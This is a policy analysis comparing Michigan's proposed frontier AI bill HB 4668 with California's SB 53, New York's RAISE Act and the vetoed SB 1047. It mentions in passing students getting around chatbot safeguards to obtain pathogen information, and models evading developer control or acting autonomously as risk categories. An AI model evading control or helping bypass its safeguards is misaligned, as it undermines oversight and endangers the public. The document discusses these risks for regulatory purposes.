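# Michigan's frontier AI transparency bill (HB 4668) compared with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

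## Why did states start writing frontier AI bills in 2025?

The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025), or HB 4668, is a proposed state law that would make the largest developers of artificial intelligence publish and follow written plans for preventing catastrophes, and hire outside auditors every year to check on them. State Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced it on June 24, 2025. It has not become law. The last action listed in LegiPlex's *Michigan 2025-2026 Regular Session All Bills*, an online tracker, is a referral to committee on March 19, 2026. California and New York took up similar bills in 2025, SB 53 and the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and both became law. Much of what the three bills include, and much of what they omit, goes back to SB 1047, a California bill that failed in 2024.

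### Frontier models and the harms at issue

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. The most capable foundation models of their time are called frontier models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples from March 2025. Newer models have since overtaken all three, so a law can't just list the models it covers. It needs a measurable proxy, usually the computing power used in training. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the total number of FLOPs used to train a model gives a rough idea of how big and expensive it is. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), this proxy works because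 progress has come mostly from putting more resources into training, so the frontier models of any moment are generally the ones that took the most computing.

The bills deal with disasters and leave out most other complaints about AI, including deepfakes, biased hiring software and lost jobs. They typically cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons built with a model's help, large cyberattacks, and a model acting with little human supervision in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. HB 4668 defines a "critical risk" as a foreseeable risk that one of these will kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

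Experts in 2025 disagreed widely about the likelihood of AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of human control. Bommasani and colleagues put both among the risks with "unclear but growing evidence", and reported that some experts thought such harms were decades away while others thought they could come within months. Some of the more striking evidence came from AI companies. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. A month later, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

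The California committee also cited a classroom exercise at MIT in which students got around chatbots' safeguards and, within an hour, had the names of four potential pandemic pathogens and instructions for making them. This is less alarming than it sounds, because nobody made anything and a determined student might have found some of the same information with a search engine. Bommasani and colleagues wanted policymakers to focus on the danger a model adds to what older technology already allowed.

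The leading companies wrote plans for these dangers before any law required them to. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) describes these "preparedness" or "responsible scaling" policies, which usually set out levels of risk a model might pose and what the company will do at each level. The 2025 bills, at least as first written, call such a plan a safety and security protocol. The company tests a model for a dangerous ability, compares the result with a threshold it has chosen, and adds protections if the model crosses it. Anthropic's policy, for instance, required stricter safeguards once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed its early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, which was set below its critical level.

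The arrangement was weak because it was voluntary. Companies chose their own thresholds, and their practices varied. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 developers on what they disclose. They averaged 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about how they reduce them. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without necessarily breaking any law.

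### What SB 1047 would have done

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to Phillips-Robins and Singer, it was the first state or federal bill to focus specifically on extreme risks from frontier models. Both houses passed it that August.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOPs and the computing cost more than $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further, became a developer under the bill only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOPs and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency was to update the FLOP thresholds every year, while the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation.

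Before training a model, the developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, write a safety and security protocol, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and operation of the model and every copy the developer controlled. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, it could not release the model. It had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state Attorney General. From 2026, it also had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the audit report, with redactions where necessary.

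The bill applied to companies that rent out computing power as well as to developers. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator of a large computing cluster had to identify the customer, assess whether they intended to train such a model, log their internet addresses, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut off the machines the customer was using.

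Liability was perhaps the most contentious part of SB 1047. The bill required developers to take reasonable care, among other duties, and let the Attorney General sue over violations, but it did not make developers liable for all harm their models caused. If a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for a repeat violation. For a model at the bill's $100 million threshold, those penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages, including punitive damages, which might far exceed the penalties after a catastrophe. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider the quality of its safety protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those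 of similar developers.

### The objections and the veto

*All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) describes the debate over California's SB 1047 just before the governor's decision. Google, Meta, OpenAI and several trade associations opposed the bill. Their main complaint was that it regulated the development of models when the harm comes from their use, and that this would slow innovation and weaken American competitiveness. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), analyzing a slightly earlier version, responded that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million to train, created no licensing system, and asked for risk assessments much like the ones developers "already claim to implement". This is a decent reply to concerns about cost, but a weaker one to the objection in principle, because the bill did place its duties on developers regardless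 of how customers used their models.

The argument over open models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, was harder. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that the bill would "shackle open-source development", since nobody would want to build on a model that its developer might have to shut down. The bill's text doesn't support that concern, because the shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, which excludes downloaded ones. But the bill also required developers to take reasonable care to keep modified copies from causing critical harm, including copies that other people had combined with other software or altered by means other than fine-tuning. A company that released an open model would have struggled to know when it had done enough. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who backed the bill as "a bare minimum", thought this burden was right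 because an open release can't be undone.

Others objected to the timing. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, thought the science of AI safety was too undeveloped to support legal requirements, and wanted lawmakers to deal with demonstrated harms first. Bengio answered that SB 1047 let developers choose their own tests. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle national security risks. Anthropic, which gave the bill measured support after some amendments, doubted that Congress would act in time and expected serious misuse to become possible in perhaps one to three years.

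Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) agreed with supporters that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". But he objected to the bill's design. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting, and that it was not based on an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading.

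One of the first two complaints is a reason to cover more models, and the other is a reason to go easier on the big ones. They are compatible only if regulation is based on use and risk instead of size, and none of the three 2025 bills takes that approach. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, still starts from the 10^26 threshold. He may have changed his mind about size, but more likely it bothered him less once the duties attached to it were lighter.

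### The California report

After the veto, Newsom asked Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Li, who had opposed SB 1047, to study the question. Their group published a draft in March 2025 and the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on June 17. The report endorses no bill, but it was influential because it changed what a bill was supposed to accomplish.

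SB 1047's supporters and opponents could not agree on whether the danger was real enough to justify strict duties. "The California Report on Frontier AI Policy," by Bommasani and colleagues, treated the lack of evidence as the problem to fix. Because governments may impose useless rules if they act early and may be too late if they wait, the report favored starting with rules that produce information. It recommended disclosure in five areas, including safety practices, security and testing before release. It also recommended whistleblower protections, legal protection for outside researchers who test models, and an incident reporting system that would start with a narrow list of harms. None of its eight principles calls for new liability, shutdown capability or monitoring of cloud customers.

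The California Report on Frontier AI Policy used the slogan "trust but verify". It cited the tobacco and oil industries as cases in which companies knew more about the harm than the public did, but explicitly did not attribute the same motives to AI firms. It argued that transparency alone is "often insufficient" for accountability and that some independent check is needed. Some of the people who commented on the draft replied that the market for such checks was immature, with no agreed standards and poor access to the models. Any bill with a compulsory audit, including Michigan's, faces the same problem.

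Legislators were more selective in following advice about which companies to cover. Bommasani and colleagues warned against using ordinary measures of company size or relying on training compute alone. They thought training compute worked best as a first filter. But all three 2025 bills began with computing power or its cost as the main test.

The link between the report and the legislation is clear in California but much weaker in New York and Michigan. The Assembly committee wrote in 2025 that SB 53 "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". In the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the three leaders of the study said the law moved the state toward the principles they had outlined. The report mentions bills already pending in New York and Illinois that combined published protocols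 with yearly audits, so legislators were considering that model before the final report came out. Lightner introduced HB 4668 one week after the final report. She or her drafters may have read the March draft, but the timing doesn't prove it.

### The vote on a federal moratorium

On July 1, 2025, a week after HB 4668 appeared, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI from President Trump's tax and spending bill, as Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025) reported. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had added the ban, which would have made bills like HB 4668 pointless through federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. White House technology advisers wanted the ban, and according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) it was the top priority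 for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta.

The margin is good evidence that senators did not want to wipe out state AI law wholesale, but not that they wanted states to regulate the risk of engineered pandemics. Hardly any of the opposition concerned frontier models. Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who offered the amendment, had earlier agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exemptions, and Inside Privacy traced her objections to state laws on children's safety and consumer privacy. According to Axios (2025), other Republicans disliked the threat to popular internet grants or wanted to keep AI rules their own states had passed.

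The vote removed an immediate threat to the state bills, though it didn't stop Congress or the White House from trying again. Wiener proposed his main transparency amendments to SB 53 the following week. But the vote can't be why states began writing these bills, since New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June and HB 4668 was already in committee.

### What the 2025 bills dropped and kept

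The three bills of mid-2025 left out the parts of SB 1047 that had caused the most trouble: liability for critical harms, the shutdown capability, and the duties on cloud providers. News coverage was sometimes unclear about liability. Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) reported that Michigan could become the first state to make technology companies "liable for preventing cyberattacks". Under the bill, a developer faces fines for failing to publish or follow its protocol or to get its audit, and the Attorney General can ask a court to stop an imminent danger. The bill does not provide for damages after a disaster.

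SB 1047 attached its duties to particular models, but Phillips-Robins and Singer noted that its successors attach them to the developer as a whole.

All three bills kept SB 1047's focus on catastrophe, its restriction to the biggest developers, and its published safety and security protocol, which had been one duty among many and now became the main requirement. California and New York also kept incident reporting, the duty to tell a public authority about a serious safety event within a set time. California and Michigan kept whistleblower protections. Only New York kept a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, and only Michigan kept the yearly third-party audit.

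## What would HB 4668 require of AI developers?

HB 4668 has seven sections, which name the act, define its terms, list what a safety and security protocol must contain, require developers to publish the protocol and report on it, require an audit, protect whistleblowers, and let the Attorney General sue. According to MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4668* (2025), the House Judiciary Committee reported the bill without amendment in September 2025, so the next committee received the text that Lightner had introduced in June. The main duties were to begin on January 1, 2026. That date has passed and the text has no grace period, so legislators would presumably set a new date if they passed the bill now.

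### Which companies the bill would cover

The bill applies to "large developers". To be one, a company must have developed a foundation model whose computing cost at least $5 million and, within the past 12 months, one or more foundation models whose computing cost at least $100 million in total. Both figures use the US market price of cloud computing when the company used the computing power, even if the company owns its chips.

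Some press accounts changed this "both" to "or". *What Guardrails Are Needed For AI*, a committee hearing report from the Lansing news service MIRS, described large developers as those that spend over $100 million a year on foundation models "or $5 million on one particular model". Under that version, a startup that had trained a single $6 million model would have to publish quarterly reports and hire an auditor, whereas it would have no duties under the bill's actual text.

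The $5 million condition hardly matters, because it exempts only a company that spent $100 million on more than 20 models without spending $5 million on any one of them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that the two-part test was aimed at DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million. On this reading, the $100 million would include the experiments that led to the final model. The drafters may have wanted that, but the text counts the computing behind "foundation models" and does not mention experimental or failed runs, so DeepSeek would have a decent argument that those runs don't count.

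Because of the 12-month limit, a company could train a $150 million model, stop training for a year, and no longer meet the definition even though people still used the model. This is unlikely at a leading lab but more plausible at one that has run out of money, which might also be tempted to skimp on safety.

The definition also isn't limited to companies that have offices, sales or users in Michigan, although the Mackinac Center's *AI bills in Michigan House follow heavy handed and punitive regulatory approach* describes the bill as covering "AI developers in Michigan". Read literally, the bill covers OpenAI in San Francisco and DeepSeek in Hangzhou on the same terms as a company in Detroit, and a developer could not avoid it by leaving the state. To enforce it, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that Michigan had jurisdiction. That would be easier against a company that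 sells subscriptions to Michigan residents than against a foreign one that posts its models online for anyone to download.

### What counts as a critical risk

The protocol, the reports and the audit all concern "critical risks", meaning risks that more than 100 people will be killed or seriously injured or that damage will exceed $1 billion. The bill covers the usual incidents involving weapons, cyberattacks and crimes that a model commits largely on its own, though the crimes must involve intent, recklessness or gross negligence. It also covers harm that another person inflicts in any of these ways, if the developer's activities made it substantially easier or more likely.

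The damage figure in the bill is $1 billion, which MIRS reported correctly, but several other accounts have it wrong. The House Fiscal Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (2025), the official staff summary, gives $1.0 million. Nichols, in a story for the Michigan Advance, gives $100 million, as does *Michigan lawmaker introduces AI misuse and ‘critical harm’ measures in Lansing* (2025). The staff summary's error is more serious because House members use these summaries when they deliberate, and at $1 million the bill would look like a law about fairly ordinary cybercrime. But the summary has no legal force, and a court would go by the bill.

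Michigan's bill follows an Illinois bill from four months earlier almost word for word. The Illinois bill, archived as AGORA's *Illinois HB 3506 (AI Safety and Security Protocol Act)* (2025), also listed a model "evading the control of its developer or user". Michigan left this out of the list, though developers would still have to consider it in their tests. If a model evaded control and did $2 billion of damage without a cyberattack or anything resembling a crime, Michigan's definition would not cover the incident.

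The item about harm by another person originally limited the whole Illinois definition. Michigan's drafters moved it into the list, where it is unclear whether it still limits anything. If a criminal got trivial help from a chatbot in carrying out an enormous cyberattack, the developer would argue that the attack counts only if the chatbot made it substantially easier. The Attorney General could reply that the list already includes a cyberattack "assisted by" a model, with no such condition. The developer's reading fits the drafting history better, but a court might not consider that history.

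### What a protocol must contain

Section 5 lists twelve subjects that a protocol must describe "in detail". On biological weapons, for example, a developer would have to give the threshold at which it would consider the risk intolerable and explain what it would do if a model crossed it. The developer would also have to describe its tests, including how they account for the possibility that someone misuses or modifies the model, runs it with more computing power, or uses it to create another model. It would have to explain how it decides whether to release a risky model, which safeguards it uses and how it knows they work, how it prevents theft by insiders and outsiders, and what it would do in an emergency.

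The developer must also explain which models it leaves out because they pose little risk, and when it will reassess a model after changing it, giving more people access to it or combining it with other software. It must identify which parts of the protocol are detailed enough for independent experts to assess, and which experts can see an unredacted version.

A developer would have to "produce, implement, follow, and conspicuously publish" the protocol. For companies that already have one, the main change would be that failing to follow it would become illegal.

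Developers would still choose what to promise in their protocols. The Illinois bill required "justifications" for the risk thresholds, while Michigan's refers to "any justification", which suggests that a developer could offer none. A company could set its threshold at a model that designs a new pandemic virus without help, promise to hold a meeting if a model reaches it, and comply by holding the meeting. This flexibility has some merit, because legislators don't have to define dangerous biological ability in a statute and companies can change their tests as the science improves. But the bill also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a more ambitious protocol is easier to violate. The main check is that anyone can read a company's protocol and compare it with a competitor's.

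A developer can also change its protocol, as long as it publishes any material change within 30 days. It could therefore loosen a threshold and release a model that the old protocol would have blocked before telling the public about the change. The protocol must state the conditions for making changes, but the developer sets those conditions.

Incident reporting works the same way. The protocol must describe when the developer will report an incident and to whom, and CSIS notes that this lets the developer decide whether and how to report. The developer would have to keep whatever promise it made, but it could promise to notify only a federal agency or only an industry group. The bill would then not require it to tell Michigan's Attorney General if someone stole one of its models.

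### Reports every 90 days

A developer must publish a transparency report at least every 90 days with the conclusions of any risk assessments it has made under its protocol. For each type of critical risk, the report must also assess whichever of the developer's models, released or not, would be the most dangerous without safeguards, unless that assessment is unchanged since the last report. The bill sets no minimum number of risk assessments, so a developer whose protocol calls for few of them would have little to report.

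If the developer has deployed a model that would be riskier without safeguards than anything it had deployed before, it must explain why and how it decided to deploy it and what protections it added. The bill's definition of "deploy" includes the company's own use of a model, except as reasonably necessary to develop that model or to evaluate it or other models. A company that kept its strongest model in-house and used it to write software would therefore have to explain that decision too.

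Suppose the bill had taken effect on time and a developer published a report on May 1, 2026. The report would cover the period from 120 days earlier to 30 days earlier, or January 1 to April 1. The next report would be due by July 30 and, if published that day, would cover April 1 to June 30. The 30-day delay gives the developer time to write, and there are no gaps between the periods as long as it publishes every 90 days. But the public might not read about a model released on April 2 until July 30, 119 days later, and the developer might have released a stronger one by then.

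Developers must also keep records of their tests and results for five years, in enough detail for qualified outsiders to repeat the tests. They don't have to publish these records, and they can redact the documents they do publish as reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction in the published version, and the Attorney General can ask to see the unredacted version. The bill gives the Attorney General no similar right to see the test records, which would often be better evidence of whether a model was dangerous.

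### The yearly audit

Every year, a developer must hire a "reputable third-party auditor" and give it all the materials the developer produced to comply with the act, plus anything else the auditor reasonably needs. The auditor must use at least one expert in corporate compliance and one in foundation model safety. The auditor must report whether the developer followed its own protocol and whether it broke the rules on false statements, publication and redactions. The report must also identify any part of the protocol that was too unclear to judge compliance, which is sensible because a developer could otherwise avoid violations by writing a vague protocol.

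The auditor would not have to judge whether the protocol is adequate. It also would not have to check whether the developer published its quarterly reports or kept its test records, because section 9 leaves out the subsection that contains those duties. The House Fiscal Agency's summary, however, implies that the audit would cover them. An auditor could still mention a missing report, but the developer could reasonably reply that this was outside the auditor's job.

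The bill doesn't define "reputable". It doesn't require auditors to be licensed or accredited, has no rule on conflicts of interest, and lets the developer choose the auditor. Section 5 refers to "financially disinterested" third parties, but section 9 does not, so a consulting firm that helped write a protocol could probably also audit it. Stricter conditions might leave developers with few auditors to choose from while the market is this young, though a ban on auditing one's own work seems modest. The bill also sets no deadline for finishing an audit. The developer has 90 days to publish the report after the auditor completes it, so a slow audit could delay the release of a bad result for much longer.

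### Fines and injunctions

If the Attorney General sues over the protocol, the reports or the audit, a court can impose a fine of up to $1 million per violation, order the developer to comply, or both. The court may consider how severe the violation was and whether it led, or could have led, to a disaster the bill covers when choosing among these.

For a company that barely qualifies as a large developer, a $1 million fine is 1% of a year's computing costs. The bill does not explain what counts as one violation. If a court counted each missing document as one violation, a company that skipped four quarterly reports and an audit would owe at most $5 million. The total could be far higher if the court counted each day of delay.

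The Attorney General can also ask for an injunction when a developer's activities present an "imminent critical risk", even if the developer has followed every rule in the act. Phillips-Robins and Singer list the bill as having no deployment restrictions, which is right in the sense that a developer needs nobody's approval to release a model, but a court could still stop a release by granting an injunction. An injunction would be hard to get in time because the Attorney General would need evidence of the danger beforehand. The bill does not guarantee incident reports, and its quarterly reports would be at least a month out of date.

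The word "imminent" is also ambiguous. A critical risk is already a risk of harm, so an "imminent" critical risk could mean that the harm is close or only that the risk is about to arise. The Attorney General would prefer the second, broader meaning, which would make it easier to sue before a release. The Illinois bill avoided the problem by referring to an imminent threat of catastrophic harm.

### Whistleblowers

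Section 11 forbids a developer from firing, threatening or otherwise penalizing employees for reporting, or being about to report, a critical risk to a federal or state authority, unless they know the report is false. This protection also covers corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisors who work on critical risks.

Michigan already has a general whistleblower law, the Michigan Legislature's *The Whistleblowers' Protection Act* (1980), but it covers only people who report a violation or suspected violation of the law. The state Supreme Court held that the violation must have happened or be under way, so the act did not protect an employee who had reported a coworker's plan to break the law, according to Justia's *Pace v. Edel-Harrison (Opinion on Application)*. HB 4668 would protect an engineer who warns that next month's model could help someone make a nerve agent, whereas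 the existing act may not, because nobody has broken a law yet.

Otherwise, section 11 borrows heavily from the 1980 act, including its weaknesses. Employees have only 90 days after the retaliation to sue. They must show by "clear and convincing" evidence that they were about to make a report, which the House Fiscal Agency explains as highly and substantially more likely to be true than untrue. The bill's wording seems to require this even of someone who has already reported, but courts would probably accept either an actual report or clear and convincing proof that one was coming, which is how a separate opinion in *Shallal v. Catholic Social Services* (Cetient) read the 1980 act. The standard is demanding but not hopeless, since in July 2026 an appeals court found a real factual question about whether a worker had been about to report safety violations (*Nichols v. Diversified Eng'g & Plastics,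 Inc*, State Bar of Michigan, 2026).

The maximum fine for violating section 11 is $500, the same as in 1980, compared with $1 million for failing to publish a report. A developer that retaliates could pay much more, because an employee who sues and wins can recover damages and legal fees and may get the job back with lost pay. Section 11 also requires an internal process through which employees can raise concerns anonymously and get monthly updates on the investigation. A developer that never set up this process would risk only a $500 fine, because employees can sue only over retaliation and the Attorney General's million-dollar fines do not apply to this section.

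The ban on retaliation doesn't cover reports made through the internal process. If a manager worked out which engineer had raised a concern inside the company and retaliated, the engineer would have no claim under section 11 without proving they were about to report to the government.

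## How does HB 4668 differ from SB 53 and the RAISE Act?

Most published comparisons of HB 4668 with SB 53 and the RAISE Act use the texts of mid-2025, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act have both changed a lot since then. California legislators removed several duties from SB 53 before Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December as the legislature had passed it in June, but Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that she did so on condition that legislators amend it. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the June text "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendment she signed on March 27, 2026 replaced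 that text with one that mostly copies SB 53.

The table uses the current California and New York laws, from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Both laws call a safety and security protocol a "frontier AI framework".

| | HB 4668 (Michigan, pending) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | SB 1047 (California, vetoed) |
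|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers with a foundation model that cost at least $5 million in computing, and at least $100 million of them in 12 months | Developers of a model trained with over 10^26 FLOPs; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Developers of a model trained with over 10^26 FLOPs and $100 million of computing; large computing clusters |
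| Harm threshold | Over 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage |
| Published documents | Protocol, report every 90 days, audit report | Protocol, report with each new frontier model | Same as SB 53 | Protocol, audit report |
| Incident reporting | Whatever the developer's protocol promises | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
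| Audits | Yearly | None | None | Yearly, from 2026 |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, plus some contractors and advisors | Employees responsible for the most serious risks | No protection in the act | Employees and some contractors |
| Limits on release | None in advance; a court can stop an imminent critical risk | None | Developer must file a disclosure statement | No release if an unreasonable risk remains |
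| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General; a new state office for disclosure statements | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, plus damages |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 in the text | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Never took effect |

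The mid-2025 versions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act were closer to Michigan's bill in some ways. SB 53 then had a threshold of 100 casualties, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, and developers would have reported incidents to the Attorney General instead of the Office of Emergency Services, as they do now. The June version of RAISE, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), also had a threshold of 100 casualties and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

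### Testing the coverage rules on one company

Suppose a company trains three models in a year, each with 8 × 10^25 FLOPs and $50 million of computing, and had revenue of $3 billion the year before. HB 4668 covers it because each model cost more than $5 million and the three together cost $150 million. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act don't cover it. The three training runs total 2.4 × 10^26 FLOPs, but both laws apply their 10^26 threshold to each model separately. The June version of RAISE would not have covered the company either, because its definition of a frontier model required 10^26 FLOPs and more than $100 million of computing, or distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs) from a model that had met both tests. Phillips-Robins and Singer described that version as avoiding FLOP thresholds, but this definition contained one.

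Now suppose the company gives one of its models another 3 × 10^25 FLOPs of reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and error on scored tasks. SB 53 and RAISE add this later training to the original run, so the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the company has all the duties in both states. If its revenue had been $300 million, it would only have to publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses, and report serious incidents. It would not need a protocol or face the $1 million penalties, which under both laws apply only to developers above the revenue line. Under HB 4668, a developer's revenue makes no difference.

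The first version of this company is plausible. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A post on the forum LessWrong cites a later clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning (backslashN 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), so Anthropic seems to be counting roughly what SB 53 counts.

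SB 53 probably still covers Anthropic. The law applies to anyone who has trained or started training a frontier model, so one model over the compute threshold is enough, even if it is unreleased. Kaplan wrote only that "most" models were below the threshold, and a commenter on the LessWrong post guessed that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models had exceeded it. The company's revenue is also far above $500 million.

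But SB 53 would not cover most of Anthropic's 2026 models, because the protocol, release reports and incident reports it requires all concern "frontier models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 FLOPs. Anthropic could release a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOPs that was better than anything else on the market, and the law would not require it to publish a risk assessment for that model. HB 4668 doesn't have this serious gap, because once a company qualifies, its protocol must cover all of its foundation models except low-risk ones.

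CSIS, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, counted only three models above 10^26 in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. These outside estimates can't include training runs that companies have kept secret, but a definition of the frontier that leaves out most of the leading models is not working as intended.

California has a slow way to fix this. Its Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and annually after that, whether to update the definitions, but the legislature would have to make any change. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adopt a different threshold without new legislation. HB 4668 requires no review of its dollar amounts, which could fail in a similar way. If a company learned to build leading models for $60 million a year, the bill would not cover it.

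### How audits came and went

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both included a compulsory audit at some point, New York's first. The Assembly print of the RAISE Act, as introduced, required a yearly independent audit of a developer's compliance with the whole act, including its requirements to put in "appropriate safeguards" and not to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The auditor would have had to judge whether the company's models were safe enough. That is much harder than checking whether a company kept its own promises, as Michigan's bill requires, and probably more useful. Fines could have reached 5% of the computing cost of the developer's frontier models for a first violation and 15% for later ones. A company with $150 million of such costs could have been fined up to $7.5 million for a first violation.

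A later New York Senate print replaced the percentages with $10 million and $30 million but kept the audit. The next print, which passed in June 2025, had no audit or whistleblower section. CSIS attributes the audit's removal to fierce opposition.

SB 53 did not require audits when Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced its main provisions on July 9, 2025. CSIS dates the addition of an audit requirement to that month, and a summary in LegiPlex's *California 2025-2026 Regular Session* describes yearly audits by independent third parties. The requirement was gone after the amendments of September 5, when the California Legislature's digest of the bill listed safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections, but no audit. The signed law requires a developer to describe its approach to using third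 parties and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, so a company could apparently comply by disclosing that none were involved.

In 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires third-party audits, a measure other states had dropped or left in committee. Much of the rest of the law resembles California's, including the 50-death threshold and the deadlines of 15 days and 24 hours for reporting incidents. So mandatory audits are politically possible, and a legislature can add them to SB 53's approach without adopting the rest of Michigan's bill.

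### Are audits worth having?

The argument for audits is that SB 53 and RAISE make it illegal for a company to break its own protocol but don't require anyone outside the company to check. The Attorney General would have to learn of a violation from an employee, a journalist or the company's own reports. Yoshua Bengio, who led work on risk mitigation for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI, has said that companies should not "grade their own homework". A rating by the nonprofit SaferAI, cited by CSIS, gives the argument some support. It found risk management "weak to very weak" at every company it examined, with a top score of 34%.

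That rating supports regulation in general more than it supports Michigan's audit, because it measures the quality of the companies' plans, which Michigan's auditors would not judge. A developer with a poor protocol could get a clean report every year, which might reassure people more than it should.

The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, argues that audits and risk assessments would drive AI development out of the state. This argument is weak because the bill's definition doesn't depend on where a developer is. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the California, New York and Illinois laws by AEI, another free-market think tank, has a better argument. It favors mandatory transparency as a starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A yearly audit of a company's own plan is less prescriptive than most rules, but it assumes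 the plan stays fixed long enough to audit.

CSIS is more concerned about auditors, because Illinois and Michigan put duties on them as well as on developers. It says that auditors could face penalties and that this might deter the small research groups now doing the work. The concern about penalties doesn't apply to HB 4668, which allows fines only against developers.

Outside evaluators now have some experience with close access to AI developers, though not with compulsory audits. In the autumn of 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other AI developers.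 An audit under HB 4668 could run into the same problem, because the bill allows redactions for trade secrets. However, Michigan's Attorney General could demand the full version, so a heavily redacted audit would be less useful to the public but still useful to the state.

### Reports every quarter or at every release

California and New York require a company to publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. In Michigan, the public might wait almost four months for the report. The California rule is clearly better for people deciding whether to use a model and for researchers looking for dangers.

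Michigan's reports are better on unreleased models because they have to cover them too. The July version of SB 53 also required companies to publish risk assessments of models they used internally. The signed law instead has them send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company picks. New York has the same rule, except that the state must agree to the schedule.

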